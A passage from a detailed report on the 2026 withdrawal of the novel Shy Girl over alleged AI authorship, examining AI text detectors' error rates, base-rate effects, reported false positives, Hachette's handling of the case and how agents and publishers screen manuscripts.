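| Jabarian and Imas: AI excerpts missed, depending on the model | 0% | 0% to 3.2% | 0% to 0.6% |
| Epoch AI: human passages flagged as AI | 0 of 165 | 0 of 165 | 16 of 165 |
| Epoch AI: AI passages missed, basic request | 0 of 99 | 1 of 99 | 1 of 99 |
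| Epoch AI: AI passages missed, imitating an author | 1 of 99 | 2 of 99 | 5 of 99 |

Pangram did best in both tests, and the choice of detector matters. Jabarian and Imas also tested RoBERTa, a free program trained on the output of a much older model, and it flagged 53% of the human-written novel excerpts as AI. GPTZero did almost as well as Pangram in Epoch AI's test even though it still relies on perplexity and burstiness, so detectors based on predictability have improved a good deal since the early ones. The detectors did better on fiction than on science. When the models imitated particular scientists, each of the three detectors missed about a quarter or more of the passages.

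Jabarian and Imas chose the cut-off for each detector that best separated human from AI text in the passages they were testing, so their figures show each detector at its best. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5 across all kinds of writing, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, while Pangram missed about 2%. Epoch AI used each detector's default verdict, as an ordinary user would.

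The human novels in the Chicago study were also old. Some had no full stops, and a program could tell most of them from a 2025 chatbot's prose by their age, much as the classifiers in the Agatha Christie experiment could. Epoch AI's fiction is a better match for *Shy Girl*, but it came from established short-story writers rather than first-time novelists who had never had an editor.

Zero errors in a test also doesn't mean the true error rate is zero. If errors are independent, finding none in 1,000 texts is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%, and finding none in 165 with a rate of up to about 1.8%. To confirm a rate of one in 10,000, a detector would have to check about 30,000 human texts without a mistake.

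### Error rates and what they mean for a pile of manuscripts

The figure of one false positive in 10,000 is Pangram's own claim. Spero gave it to McKenzie, and a company spokesperson gave it to Semafor. The company now reports one error in about 24,000 documents for Pangram 4, a newer and larger model, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*.

The rate varies with the kind of writing. In the company's tests of version 3.1, the software flagged none of 10,495 pieces of long creative writing in English but 3.5% of 12,769 poems, which is 350 times the advertised rate. Ballard also writes poetry, but *Shy Girl* is prose, so the creative writing figure is more relevant.

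The error rate also depends on which labels count as errors. The Decoder's *Pangram 3.0 AI text detector claims up to 99.98% accuracy* gives the company's figures for human essays. The software labeled one in 700 as slightly AI-assisted, one in 7,500 as moderately AI-assisted, and 99.84% as fully human. If every label except "human" counts as an error, as in the formula for ebooks, the error rate is about one in 600.

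Even an accurate error rate doesn't tell a publisher how many of its flagged books are false alarms, because that also depends on how many AI-written books are in the pile. Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 manuscripts, of which AI wrote 500, and a detector catches 99% of those, or 495. The other 9,500 are human, and the number it wrongly flags changes sharply with the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | AI manuscripts flagged | Human manuscripts flagged | Share of flagged manuscripts that are human |
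|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (Pangram's claim) | 495 | about 1 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 495 | 95 | 16% |
| 9.7% (Originality.ai on Epoch AI's human fiction) | 495 | about 921 | 65% |

If 1% of 10,000 manuscripts were AI-written, a detector that is right 99% of the time about both AI-written and human-written books would be wrong about half of the authors it flagged. If only 50 of the manuscripts were AI-written, it would catch about 50 and wrongly flag about 100, so two-thirds of the accused authors would be innocent. Wheeler points out that nobody knows the true share of AI writing in any real collection, only in collections that researchers have assembled.

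A writer's risk of being falsely accused also grows with each test. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, assumed that Pangram's claimed false positive rate of one in 10,000 was correct and applied it to students who submit 500 to 1,000 pieces of work over four years. Between 5% and 10% of them would be falsely accused at least once before graduating, according to *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* (Requarth, 2026).

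*Shy Girl* was not selected for testing at random. *Growing AI Scandal With Careers At Stake* (2026) describes a pattern in which a crowd suspects a text and Pangram then appears to confirm the suspicion. In one respect this makes a false alarm less likely, since a book that many readers already suspect is more likely than average to be AI-generated. But the prose that makes readers suspicious may also trigger the detector, in which case the readers' suspicion and the detector's result are not independent evidence. The most useful error rate for Ballard's case would be the one for human novels that strike readers as machine-written, which neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI measured.

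### Reported false positives

Kathleen Schmidt, a publishing veteran, ran her own newsletter through Pangram and got a score of 80%, although she had written it all herself. The literary agent Erin Niumata reported this in *The $2.5 Million Question* and concluded that a tool with "that failure rate" should never end a career. But 80% is the share of one text that the software flagged, not a failure rate. Niumata doesn't identify the newsletter issue or the Pangram version, which makes the test hard to repeat.

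A case like this is also to be expected if the company's claimed false positive rate of one in 10,000 is right. The newsletter platform Substack began letting readers scan posts with Pangram in the summer of 2026, and at that rate a million scanned posts by human writers would produce about 100 false positives. High scores on everything Schmidt writes would be much stronger evidence against the claim than a high score on one post.

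Writers have complained about other detectors too. The Irish Times' *After the Shy Girl controversy*, a reprint from The New York Times, describes Antonio Bricio, an engineering consultant in Mexico who had just drafted his first novel. He says he uses AI only to translate the occasional word or phrase from Spanish. After the cancellation he paid for Originality.ai and uploaded a chapter, and it reported 100% confidence that he had used AI. He deleted some of the sentences it had flagged and tried again, and it reported 100% confidence that a human had written the chapter. The thriller writer Andrea Bartz got a score of 82% from a checker called Ace, which then offered to "humanise" her text.

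Bricio's experience is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that Originality.ai wrongly flagged about one in ten passages of human fiction. It is weak evidence about Pangram, which flagged none of the same passages. The two percentages reported in the news aren't comparable, because Bricio's 100% measured confidence and Spero's 78% measured a share of the text.

DeBoer found similar reversals in Pangram. An accuser had tested a 300-word section of one of his essays, and the software labeled it 100% AI with high confidence. DeBoer says he wrote the essay without AI. When he submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, Pangram labeled it 100% human, also with high confidence. He then split the flagged section into smaller pieces, and Pangram labeled those human too.

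Pangram's handling of windows probably explains part of this. In a long text, the software smooths the scores of neighboring windows and removes outliers, so one suspicious section among thousands of human-looking words can be missing from the result. DeBoer also added 71 words by ChatGPT to 239 of his own, and Pangram labeled the whole passage AI-generated. The company says it cannot separate human and AI text at the level of words or sentences. A whole novel gives the software far more text to analyze than a 300-word passage, and one odd passage would barely change the novel's score. But where human and AI sentences alternate within a page, as they might after a partial rewrite, the percentage only roughly indicates how many of them are AI-generated.

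Results can also change between runs. Requarth reports that a Wall Street Journal columnist retested three opinion pieces that researchers had classified with Pangram. The researchers' database listed one as partly AI, but it was labelled entirely human in the retest, and the labels on the other two also changed. Requarth first concluded from this and other problems that detectors were suitable only for studying large-scale trends. In April 2026, after calling independent computer scientists, he added a correction saying that Pangram was "quite accurate on fully AI-generated text from major models". He still thinks detector companies underestimate how often their products fail outside the companies' own tests.

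Requarth also objects to Spero's role. Pangram's 2024 technical report, which Spero co-wrote, strongly discouraged relying on the software alone to decide cases of academic cheating. Two years later he was posting its results about named journalists and urging publishers to adopt strict AI policies while selling them the software to check for AI text. His commercial interest is a reason to prefer the figures from Chicago and Epoch AI to Pangram's own, although the figures for fiction mostly agree.

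### Errors that follow one writer's style

DeBoer raises another objection that applies directly to a novel. A writer who happens to use the features Pangram responds to will use them again and again. In about fifteen minutes, he wrote a hundred-word paragraph against free school lunches that Pangram labeled 100% AI with high confidence. He was trying to fool it, but he argues that some people must write that way naturally.

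Chance errors could not produce a score like Ballard's. If a novel were split into 200 windows, each with an independent one-in-600 risk of being wrongly flagged, the detector would flag an average of one window in every three human-written novels. Flagging 156 windows (78 per cent) in a single human-written novel would be practically impossible. Either AI had a large part in the text or something about the prose triggers the detector throughout. The number of flagged windows is therefore weaker evidence of AI authorship than it looks, because after the first few, they mostly confirm that the book has a consistent style.

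Epoch AI's data suggest that Pangram regularly mistakes few writers' styles for AI. Epoch AI tested five passages by each of 33 fiction writers, and Pangram flagged none of them. If one writer in ten had a style that regularly misled the software, a sample of 33 would include at least one such writer about 97% of the time. If the figure were one in fifty, the sample would include none about half the time. The test therefore can't rule out a small minority of such writers, and a novelist whose readers already think she sounds like a chatbot is more likely than most to be one of them.

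The Drey Dossier suggests that bias could make matters worse. It cites a Stanford study in which detectors flagged non-native English speakers more often than native ones, and another that found prejudice against African American English in language models. Ballard is Black, though the writer says explicitly that this is not a claim about how she writes. Neither finding concerns the January 2026 version of Pangram. Emi and colleagues report that Pangram flagged none of 91 essays by non-native speakers from the best-known study of the problem, but they also warn that a company can easily train a detector on a public test set. Joseph Reagle, in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, ran a small check with text much less likely to be in anyone's training data. Pangram labeled all 278 pre-ChatGPT student responses he sampled as human.

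It is easier to make a detector miss AI writing than to make it flag human writing, because specially trained models can write prose that detectors mostly label as human. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of human authorship than a high score is of AI authorship.

### The score and the two accounts of the manuscript

Ballard says her editor used AI, and many of her critics assume that she used it herself. Either account can explain a high score, because both put AI-generated sentences in the book. Pangram's top label covers human drafts that AI has heavily rewritten, and Spero's phrase "very heavily A.I. assisted" allows for this too. The Chicago study also found that the software detected every human-written novel excerpt that a model had reworded.

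The score is better evidence of how much of the book AI changed. In January Ballard wrote that the editor might have put parts of it through an AI tool. If even two-thirds of the text that Pangram flagged was correctly labeled, those parts made up more than half of the novel. A light edit, such as formatting and correcting typos, would not normally produce that result, but an editor who pasted in chapter after chapter and kept the rewritten versions could have caused it.

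Like the list of tells, Pangram's score cannot show who used the chatbot or who came up with the story. In *Testing Pangram's AI detection on Substack*, Eric Dodds had AI produce an outline and then wrote the text by hand, and the software scored it as 100% human. Pangram responds to wording, so it can also flag a text as AI when a person invented the plot.

Running the same software on other texts could help test Ballard's account. The most useful would be the draft she gave her editor. If a dated copy scored as human and the published version scored 78%, that would support her account. If the draft also scored high, either it already contained AI text or Ballard's own style misleads the detector, and testing something she wrote before ChatGPT could help decide between those two. Wildfire's edition includes a new section and a short story that were not in the version her acquaintance edited.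 Scoring those pages separately would show whether the prose Pangram flagged is confined to the text the acquaintance edited.

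## Hachette's withdrawal and Ballard's denial, March 2026

### How the evidence reached Hachette

Spero's January post about *Shy Girl* attracted little notice at first. It got 2,125 views and 17 likes, according to The Drey Dossier's *the shy girl ai scandal is way worse*, by a blogger who has been in contact with Ballard and defends her. In early February, a recently hired Pangram account executive mentioned the online argument to Thad McIlroy, the publishing consultant. McIlroy had not heard of the book, but he thought there might be a news story in whether a machine had written it and whether Hachette knew.

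McIlroy needed a copy to test, but European retailers refused to sell him the British ebook because of territorial restrictions, so he asked a friend in Austria for a file without copy protection. He converted it to a Word document, cut the bonus section and the short story, and sent the rest to Pangram, which reported overnight that 78.4% of it was AI-generated. He says two competing detectors, Originality.ai and GPTZero, supported the result, but he does not give their scores.

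The Drey Dossier later asked McIlroy where the file came from. He replied that his friend had described it as a purchased copy, that he wasn't sure which retailer had sold it, and that he had never checked whether it was the Wildfire edition or the self-published one. His essay suggests it was the Wildfire edition, because only that edition contained the material he cut. The edition could matter because Ballard blames the editing of the self-published version. But it probably changed the score very little, because McIlroy compared the two editions and found few changes to the novel itself beyond copy-edits.

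McIlroy took the story to John Maher, news editor of The New York Times Book Review. Maher could not commission an industry consultant to write it, so he assigned it to Alexandra Alter, who covers publishing for the paper. She first emailed McIlroy on 6 February, and they exchanged messages and calls for five weeks. He urged her to hurry because he feared the story would appear after the American edition went on sale.

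The Week reports that the Times also ran its own analysis with several detection tools and found gaps in logic, too many melodramatic adjectives and an over-reliance on the rule of three. The Week doesn't name the tools or give their scores. Detectors don't normally report faults like gaps in logic, so someone at the paper presumably also read the text closely. But readers had been posting much the same list since January, so the Times's reading may not have been independent of theirs.

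SHuSH complains that the longer of the Times's two articles makes it seem that the paper and Pangram tested the novel on their own initiative. The article barely mentions McIlroy, so its readers could not know that the story had begun with an employee of Pangram, the company that produced the main figure. The Drey Dossier calls this a sales "pipeline", but says it isn't accusing anyone of planning it. The objection applies less to the supporting results from GPTZero and Originality.ai, which compete with Pangram and have no reason to make its scores look good.

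### The cancellation

The Times approached Hachette on Wednesday 18 March. On Thursday the company told the paper that Orbit would not publish the novel in the United States and that it would discontinue the British edition. By that afternoon the book had disappeared from Amazon and Hachette's website. The Drey Dossier dates the paper's approach to the 19th, but the Times itself wrote that the cancellation came the day after it approached Hachette.

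Wildfire's edition had been on sale for about four and a half months and had sold around 1,800 print copies, according to NielsenIQ BookData figures that The Independent reported. That count excludes ebooks, but the British sales at stake were small for a company of Hachette's size.

Reports disagree about when the American edition was due. Orbit planned to publish on 7 April, and both Publishers Weekly and McIlroy give April. Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (2026) gives 19 May, and The Washington Times also says May. The Times wrote only "this spring", which fits both. Orbit may have moved the date after announcing it. It also seems to have changed the price, since the January review in Publishers Weekly lists the paperback at $18.99 instead of $19.99. If the April date still stood, Hachette cancelled 19 days before publication, by which time a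 publisher would normally have printed the copies and begun shipping them. If the date was in May, it had two months, enough time to question Ballard and look at her drafts.

The Times called *Shy Girl* apparently the first commercial novel that a major house had pulled over evidence of AI use, but it could only count public cancellations, and publishers often drop books without explaining why. Counter Craft's *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel*, by the novelist Lincoln Michel, adds that publishers had already released several books written partly or entirely by language models, but in those cases the authors had disclosed the AI use to both the publisher and readers.

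### The review that Hachette says it carried out

Hachette said little in public. A spokeswoman told the Times that the company "remains committed to protecting original creative expression and storytelling". She added that Hachette requires original work and asks authors to disclose AI use. The Times reported that Orbit made its decision after a thorough and lengthy review of the text. Hachette described the review to The Wall Street Journal as a lengthy investigation.

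The company has published no findings from this review. It has not said when the review began, who carried it out, which edition they read or whether they used an AI detector. It also has not said whether anyone asked Ballard for an explanation or for the draft she had given her editor.

The timing makes it hard to accept that the review was "lengthy". SHuSH points out that it appears to have taken place within 24 hours of Hachette's learning about the Times's story. Counter Craft quotes Jane Friedman, who reports on the book business, as also thinking that the company cancelled only after the newspaper's questions. Hachette says Orbit had "decided to cancel the book" before the article appeared, according to Somers (2026) in *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated*. But the article announced the cancellation, so the decision had to come first, and one made on Wednesday night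 in response to the Times would still fit the company's wording.

Hachette could have found grounds for suspicion very quickly, since an editor can read a 250-page novel in a day and Pangram had returned McIlroy's result overnight. It may instead have started its review earlier, perhaps after the YouTube video in January. In that case the review really was lengthy, but the company kept selling the British edition and preparing the American one while it investigated. McIlroy has wondered whether the Times delayed its story to give Hachette time to work out a response. He offers no evidence for this, and the Times's own chronology contradicts it.

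Hachette did not say in any of its quoted statements that AI wrote *Shy Girl*, but some news outlets attributed that conclusion to it. The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves* reported that the company had concluded that large portions of the book were AI-generated, and the headline on Somers's article gives this as the reason for the cancellation. Wall (2026), in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, more carefully referred to accusations and to what the Times "claimed was evidence". Hachette may have been vague for legal reasons, because a publisher that accuses its own author of using AI could face a defamation claim. The vagueness also left Ballard with no specific finding to answer.

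In June, David Shelley, chief executive of Hachette Book Group, was asked about AI text at the US Book Show, a trade conference. He said the company had no systemic way of checking for AI authorship and that detection programs were largely imperfect, according to Hershberger (2026), in *US Book Show Sessions on AI, Growth*. He also did not want to encourage a "culture of suspicion or disbelief of authors". Shelley did not mention *Shy Girl*, though Dan Holloway, news editor of the Alliance of Independent Authors, connected the remarks to the case. The remarks make the basis for Hachette's March decision harder to understand. The company may have relied on detectors, which its chief executive distrusts, or on the reading of editors who had already worked on the text without noticing anything, or at least without acting on it.

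### Ballard's answer

In her comment under the YouTube video two months before the cancellation, Ballard said that a member of her writing group had changed much of the wording. She also claimed that she had not had time for a final pass to check the changes, according to Counter Craft. In March she told the Times by email that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version had used AI. She told The Wall Street Journal that she "did not personally use AI".

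She would not go into detail because she was pursuing legal action. She also gave the Journal a warning for other writers: "please do your research on editors before trusting them with your work". She said that the controversy had badly affected her mental health and that her name was "ruined for something I didn't even personally do". Her Instagram account went offline.

Ballard told The Drey Dossier that the Times first contacted her on 19 March, the day of the cancellation. She must have replied within hours, because Newser was quoting her denial by 2:15 the next morning, US Central time. Her reply came too late to affect Hachette's decision, unless the company had asked her separately.

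No lawsuit by Ballard appears to have become public by early December 2026. She mentioned legal action when she made her claim about the editing, so the acquaintance is the most likely defendant, but the press reports that quote her do not name one. The acquaintance seems never to have come forward or been named, so only her account of the editing is public. James Taranto, an editor at The Wall Street Journal, suggested in April that Ballard could instead sue her accusers for defamation, interference with her contract and copyright violation. There also seems to be no news of a new book or of what happened to *Sugar*, her first novel.

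### What her account explains

An edit like the one Ballard describes would account for most of the evidence in the text, including the high detector score. It would also explain why overworked prose appears alongside typos and broken pages, if someone pasted rewritten chapters into a file that nobody then proofread. Rewriting most of a novel by hand would be an enormous job for an acquaintance, but it might take only a few evenings with a chatbot.

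Ballard says she knew that her acquaintance had changed a lot of the wording, so she could have accepted unfamiliar sentences as the acquaintance's without suspecting that a machine had written them. This might explain why she would not have objected to them during her months of work with Wildfire, even though authors normally read the copy-edited manuscript and the proofs before a book goes to print.

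Ballard's statements became more definite between January and March. She first said the editor may have used AI, and later said the editor had. She has not said what made her certain, though she might have asked the editor or found something in the files in the meantime. Descriptions of the editor also vary: Ballard's January comment mentioned a member of her writing group, the Times described an acquaintance she had hired, and Publishers Weekly referred to a friend. These could all be the same person, and some of the difference may come from reporters' paraphrases.

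Counter Craft reports that critics see the usual signs of a language model in Ballard's interviews. These are harder for her to explain, because the novel's editor presumably never touched the interviews. In a 2025 interview quoted by The Independent, she said modern horror was about "what scares us now, not just what scared people 50 years ago". A contrast like that is slight evidence, since people have always talked this way. Even if she had polished a written interview with a chatbot, that would not show she had used one for the novel. And if this is simply how she writes, her natural style may have contributed to the suspicion of the book, and the editor might be less to blame than she believes.

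### Documents that could decide the matter

The edit probably took place in late 2024 or the first weeks of 2025, because NetGalley members were already rating the book that January. Anyone checking Ballard's account would therefore look for files and messages from those few months.

| Document | Who should have it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| The draft Ballard sent, attached to a dated email | Ballard and the editor | Whether the suspect sentences were there before the edit |
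| The file the editor sent back | Ballard and the editor | Which sentences the edit changed |
| Messages and payments arranging the work | Ballard and the editor | Whether she hired someone, and what she asked for |
| The editor's chatbot history | The editor and perhaps the AI company | Whether the editor pasted in chapters and kept the rewritten versions |
| Hachette's questions about AI and Ballard's replies | Hachette and Ballard | Whether the company asked, and whether she mentioned the edit |
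| Notes from Hachette's review | Hachette | When the review began and what it found |

Someone could run Ballard's draft through a detector and also compare it line by line with the file the editor sent back. Strained similes that appear only in the edited version came from the edit, and the editor's chat history could show whether AI wrote them. Copies held by an email provider would be more convincing than files on Ballard's laptop, because file dates are easy to change. An empty chatbot history would prove little about either Ballard or the editor, since users can delete conversations or open another account.

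In a lawsuit, each side could demand many of these records from the other. Lawyers often advise clients not to discuss a case before then, so Ballard's silence is no sign that the records don't exist, though it leaves the public with only her word.

### The argument over Hachette's conduct

McIlroy, who had taken the story to the Times, became one of Hachette's harshest critics. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to think nobody connected with the book knew about the accusations, because publishers buy self-published novels largely because people are talking about them online. He says the first accusations appeared five or six months before Hachette announced the book, and SHuSH gives a similar figure.

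The posts with clear dates don't support that. The earliest is the Goodreads review of 24 July 2025, which appeared six days before Orbit's announcement and weeks after Wildfire's editor had spoken to The Bookseller about the book. In early 2026 McIlroy described a Reddit thread he had been sent as a year old, but the thread that set off the controversy dates from January 2026. Unless there were earlier accusations, Wildfire bought the novel before anyone had publicly questioned who wrote it. McIlroy's criticism is much stronger for the last two months before the cancellation, when Hachette was still selling the book even though the YouTube video had made the accusation widely known.

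McIlroy also complains that Hachette "threw Mia Ballard under the bus" without giving her a chance to defend herself. He argues that it could have published the book with a clear advisory and let readers judge. McIlroy had not given her that chance either; he says he would have liked to interview her but found no contact details, and that asking Hachette would have alerted the company to the story.

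The Drey Dossier contrasts Ballard's treatment with McIlroy's own experience in July 2024, when Ingram, a large American book distributor, withdrew his book about AI in publishing after an automated filter identified it as AI-generated. McIlroy said AI had touched about 1% of it. After he complained on LinkedIn, an Ingram executive offered to help within hours, and the book was available again by the following Monday. Ballard had no such connections and had sold her novel without an agent, who would normally have asked to see the evidence and argued for more time. Jennifer Weltz, president of the Jean V. Naggar Literary Agency, told Publishers Weekly that communication and transparency had been "the downfall here".

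Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, doubts that ethics had much to do with the withdrawal. She told Publishers Weekly that limits on authors' use of AI tend to reflect "a market position rather than purely an ethical principle", and that Hachette became concerned once reviewers and readers began to object. She also pointed out that Hachette itself uses AI to write short marketing texts, which it classes as "operational" and not "creative" work, while admitting that the line can be difficult to draw. But readers had been objecting loudly since January, and Hachette acted only when a national newspaper was about to report the story. The book had so few British sales that the publicity was a much bigger threat to the company than losing them.

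Michel argues for withdrawal in Counter Craft and considers the commercial motive legitimate. Readers can get AI-generated fiction more cheaply elsewhere, so traditional publishers depend on being trusted to vet what they sell. A publisher that knowingly keeps such a book in print damages its reputation with reviewers and the authors it hopes to sign. Michel compares the case to plagiarism, for which publishers also withdraw books. He thinks Ballard seems to have lied and to have signed a contract stating that she was the sole author, but she denies having used AI herself.

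However, his argument doesn't depend on her having lied. He writes that authors are responsible for the edits they accept. Ballard herself says that someone else used AI to change much of her wording. If that is true, Hachette could no longer honestly present the text as her own work. It had good reason to stop selling that version whichever account is true.

That is a reason to withdraw the text, but it doesn't settle how Hachette should have treated the author. A publisher that believed Ballard might be telling the truth could have suspended sales, postponed the American edition and asked for her original draft. If the draft turned out to be her own work, Orbit could have edited and published it instead.

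## How agents and publishers check manuscripts for AI

After the cancellation, reporters asked publishers how they screened manuscripts for AI text, and most would not answer. Dorn (2026) contacted more than 30 book editors for *Publishers don't know how to deal with AI*, and none would tell her anything. Penguin Random House was the only Big Five company to reply to the trade press, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026). It had trained its editors to "set parameters around A.I. use" with authors and illustrators, which means talking to them rather than testing their manuscripts. The Irish Times reported in April that most large houses had no clear rules and trusted writers to be open. In October, some Canadian publishers still relied on trust. Coach House Books asks writers to disclose any AI-generated material and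 considers available detectors unreliable, according to McGrath's *Publishers rely on trust, not tech, to ensure books aren't AI-generated* (2026).

### Query letters

Literary agents are usually the first people in publishing who could notice AI text. One agent, Kate Nash, received a query letter that still contained the writer's chatbot prompt. This shows only that AI helped with the letter, and a more careful writer would have deleted the prompt.

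Joe Biel, the founder of Microcosm Publishing, told Friedman in July 2025 that his team received AI-generated material every day. He said they could recognize it because it "says nothing at length", but he wouldn't know about any they missed. Emma Dries of Triangle House Literary told The Wall Street Journal, for an August 2026 report that To Vima reprinted, that she had more queries than ever and suspected writers were using language models to send them out in bulk.

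Most AI text probably fails at this stage without anyone identifying it, because agents reject nearly everything. Kate McKean, an agent who writes a newsletter for authors, says that if a manuscript felt like AI to her, she had probably found it boring or too familiar and would reject it for that reason. McKean (2026) writes in *Are Agents Running Your Work Through Pangram?* that she would probably reject even a manuscript she thought was great if she suspected AI. She argues that another agent will take the book if a person really wrote it. But the next agent may have the same mistaken suspicion, and the writer would then get a series of ordinary rejections without learning that anyone suspected AI.

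Some agents ask about AI before they read anything. Vicky Weber of the Creative Media Agency includes a question about it in QueryManager, an online submission form. If a writer answers yes, the software blocks the query. It had blocked about 25 by July 2025. But the writer can submit again with a different answer, so the question mainly stops people who are honest or unsure what it covers. McKean's form works the same way.

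Honest writers may also struggle to answer, because agents disagree about what counts as using AI:

| Use of AI | Weber | McKean | Agency contract used by Sara O'Keefe | Strictest agents in the Journal report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background research | Allowed as support for the writer's own work | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Plot and character | Allowed for sparking ideas | Refused if the chatbot makes changes or decisions | Refused | Refused |
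| Writing the prose | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |

In a 2025 survey that the ghostwriter and analyst Josh Bernoff ran with the company Gotham Ghostwriters, 42% of fiction authors said they used AI, but only 11% admitted using it to generate publishable text. If those figures held for writers seeking agents, and everyone answered truthfully, a ban on all AI use would exclude nearly four times as many writers as a ban on AI-generated prose. Dries was excited by one nonfiction writer's work but turned the writer down after they admitted often using AI for inspiration. The writer already had several other offers of representation.

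### Signing an author and selling the book

An agent who takes on a novel reads all of it, usually suggests revisions, and then reads the new drafts. Reading several drafts can expose AI use that a single reading would miss. Biel says established authors have used AI and denied it, but his editors could tell because the tone and quality differed so much from most revisions. This comparison is harder with a first novel because the agent may have nothing else by the author.

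In November 2026 Sara O'Keefe of the London agency Andrew Nurnberg Associates dropped her client Kathryn O'Connor Mertens after trying nearly every check available to an agent. She described the checks in a letter to colleagues, which Schmidt reprinted. O'Keefe asked O'Connor Mertens when signing her whether she had used AI, and she said no. The agency's contract banned AI for anything beyond background research. O'Keefe also ran portions of the novel, *Wild Horse Country*, through detectors from Grammarly and Winston AI, and both classed them as human-written. Then a British publisher tested the manuscript with Pangram and told her that the result indicated AI-generated text. O'Connor Mertens denies using AI to write the book and says she used Grammarly only for punctuation, grammar and formatting, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026).

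O'Keefe's letter doesn't explain why the detectors disagreed. She may have tested chapters that Pangram would also have labeled human. The other two programs may be less accurate, or Pangram may have been wrong. Running all three on the same complete file and comparing the passages they flag would help. O'Keefe told colleagues that the Pangram result contradicted her client's account, and she ended the relationship the day she heard about the result.

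Europa Content, the agency representing Jerry Falade, also says it vetted his crime novel with him for AI use while publishers were considering it. SmarterArticles reports that the agency later said it could no longer substantiate what it had been told. Falade denies that AI wrote the book and says he used it only for research. By then fourteen publishers had bid for the novel, according to The Week's *When bots write books*. If the allegation is true, their editors either missed the AI text or noticed something and bid anyway.

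*Shy Girl* skipped this stage because Ballard had no agent. Sales without an agent are still fairly rare, but one agent told Dorn that colleagues now scan Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's ebook subscription service, for promising books.

### Inside the publishing house

Someone who works in corporate publishing told Dorn that layoffs had mostly hit managing editors, who oversee the whole process, and copy-editors. The remaining staff handle more books and sometimes skip steps. Publishers once did more of the structural editing themselves, but they now expect agencies to deliver manuscripts that are nearly ready to print. An editor can therefore assume that an agent has already examined a book closely, while the agent assumes that the publisher will. Bernoff, the survey's author, argues in *The endgame of publishing's AI-generated book problem* that editors have no time to check whether a text might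 be AI-generated, so it is unrealistic to say that publishers "should just know".

Understaffing only partly explains what happened to *Shy Girl*. Wildfire's editor worked on the text with Ballard, and a copy editor reviewed it. More hours with the manuscript might not have helped readers who didn't know what AI prose looks like. In the experiment by Russell and colleagues, inexperienced readers were bad at identifying AI text but still confident in their answers. Training editors to recognize AI text, or finding out which of them are already good at it, would help a publisher more than just giving them more time.

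The market for genre fiction also makes predictable writing less suspicious. Dorn points out that agents and editors ask for familiar tropes, such as enemies who become lovers, and for "comps", recent successful books to compare a new one to. A language model is good at recombining familiar material, so an editor looking for a cross between two known novels may see the predictability of its writing as a selling point.

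### Who uses detectors

Accounts of how often publishers use detectors conflict. After the cancellation, an editor at a Big Five company told The Guardian that publishers run several detectors and still feel exposed. At about the same time, Friedman wrote that she did not believe any Big Five or commercial publisher made "widespread, institutional use" of them. Both could be right if individual editors were testing manuscripts without a company policy. In *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts* (September 2026), Friedman guessed that many publishers used detectors without disclosing it, and noted that large corporations don't always know what their thousands of employees are doing.

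By then at least one of the Big Five, Penguin Random House, had said publicly that it used detection software. Cornerstone, one of its British divisions, was reportedly the publisher that tested *Wild Horse Country*, according to *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing About Authors' AI* (Friedman, 2026). Hachette's chief executive, by contrast, had said in June that the company had no systematic way to check.

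Agents' practices vary just as much. The Journal found some who don't ask about AI and hope it never comes up, some who refuse writers who use it even for research, and others who run detectors. McKean wrote in December that 99.9% of the time, a figure she meant as a joke, agents would not run a writer's work through Pangram, though she knew of at least one who had. O'Keefe had used two other detectors, and Jennifer Herrera's agency, David Black, was already discussing in July 2025 whether to buy one.

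Some publishers also use a detector's score to start a conversation with an author they have already signed, because editors find that easier than making what feels like a personal accusation. Pangram's report on a manuscript shows the flagged passages, so an editor can see whether they are scattered or fill whole chapters. Friedman suggests telling the author that AI seems to have been involved and asking how, but she adds that some agents and publishers no longer trust the answer.

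### Why a suspicious manuscript can still get through

No industry-wide rule makes anyone responsible for testing manuscripts. "I am not the AI police," McKean writes, and Dries complains that agents and editors are now being asked to act as police. Agents and editors also have a financial reason not to check too closely. An agent earns commission only if the book sells, and an editor who raises doubts during an auction may lose the book to a rival that then publishes it successfully.

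Publishers have not agreed on a threshold either. A publisher could test every manuscript and still not know whether to reject a novel that scores 10%, 40% or 78%, or whether to count lightly assisted passages. One Big Five executive told the Journal that norms differ between imprints and even between editors. *Book Publishing Doesn't Know What It Thinks About AI—and It Shows*, by the publisher Brooke Warner, describes the result as "every publisher for itself". Brian Murray, chief executive of HarperCollins, has said that AI issues "need industrywide solutions". Bernoff expects those to take years, if they come at all.

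Testing also means uploading an unpublished book to another company's software. The Authors Guild, a writers' organization, says that people in the industry should get an author's written permission before putting a manuscript into a consumer chatbot. Friedman reported in 2025 that detectors, which are separate products, did not train on the texts they checked or share them with AI companies. Still, an author may object, and some agents and publishers may prefer not to ask. Friedman sees no clear legal standard that would let a writer sue over an upload unless a contract forbids it. McKean offers writers a notice to put on their manuscripts that refuses permission for detectors and language models, but she doesn't know whether it will help.

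Fear of accusing an innocent author is probably the most defensible reason for caution. Noorda, the publishing researcher who criticized Hachette's motives, told Publishers Weekly that accusations would inevitably fall on writers who had not used AI. Lit Hub's *It's getting harder to spot AI in contemporary publishing* calls detectors "ruinous to new authors at worst". By October the Authors Guild had issued guidance for publishers on using detectors, *AI Best Practices for Publishers* (2026), which noted that many authors feared wrongful accusations.

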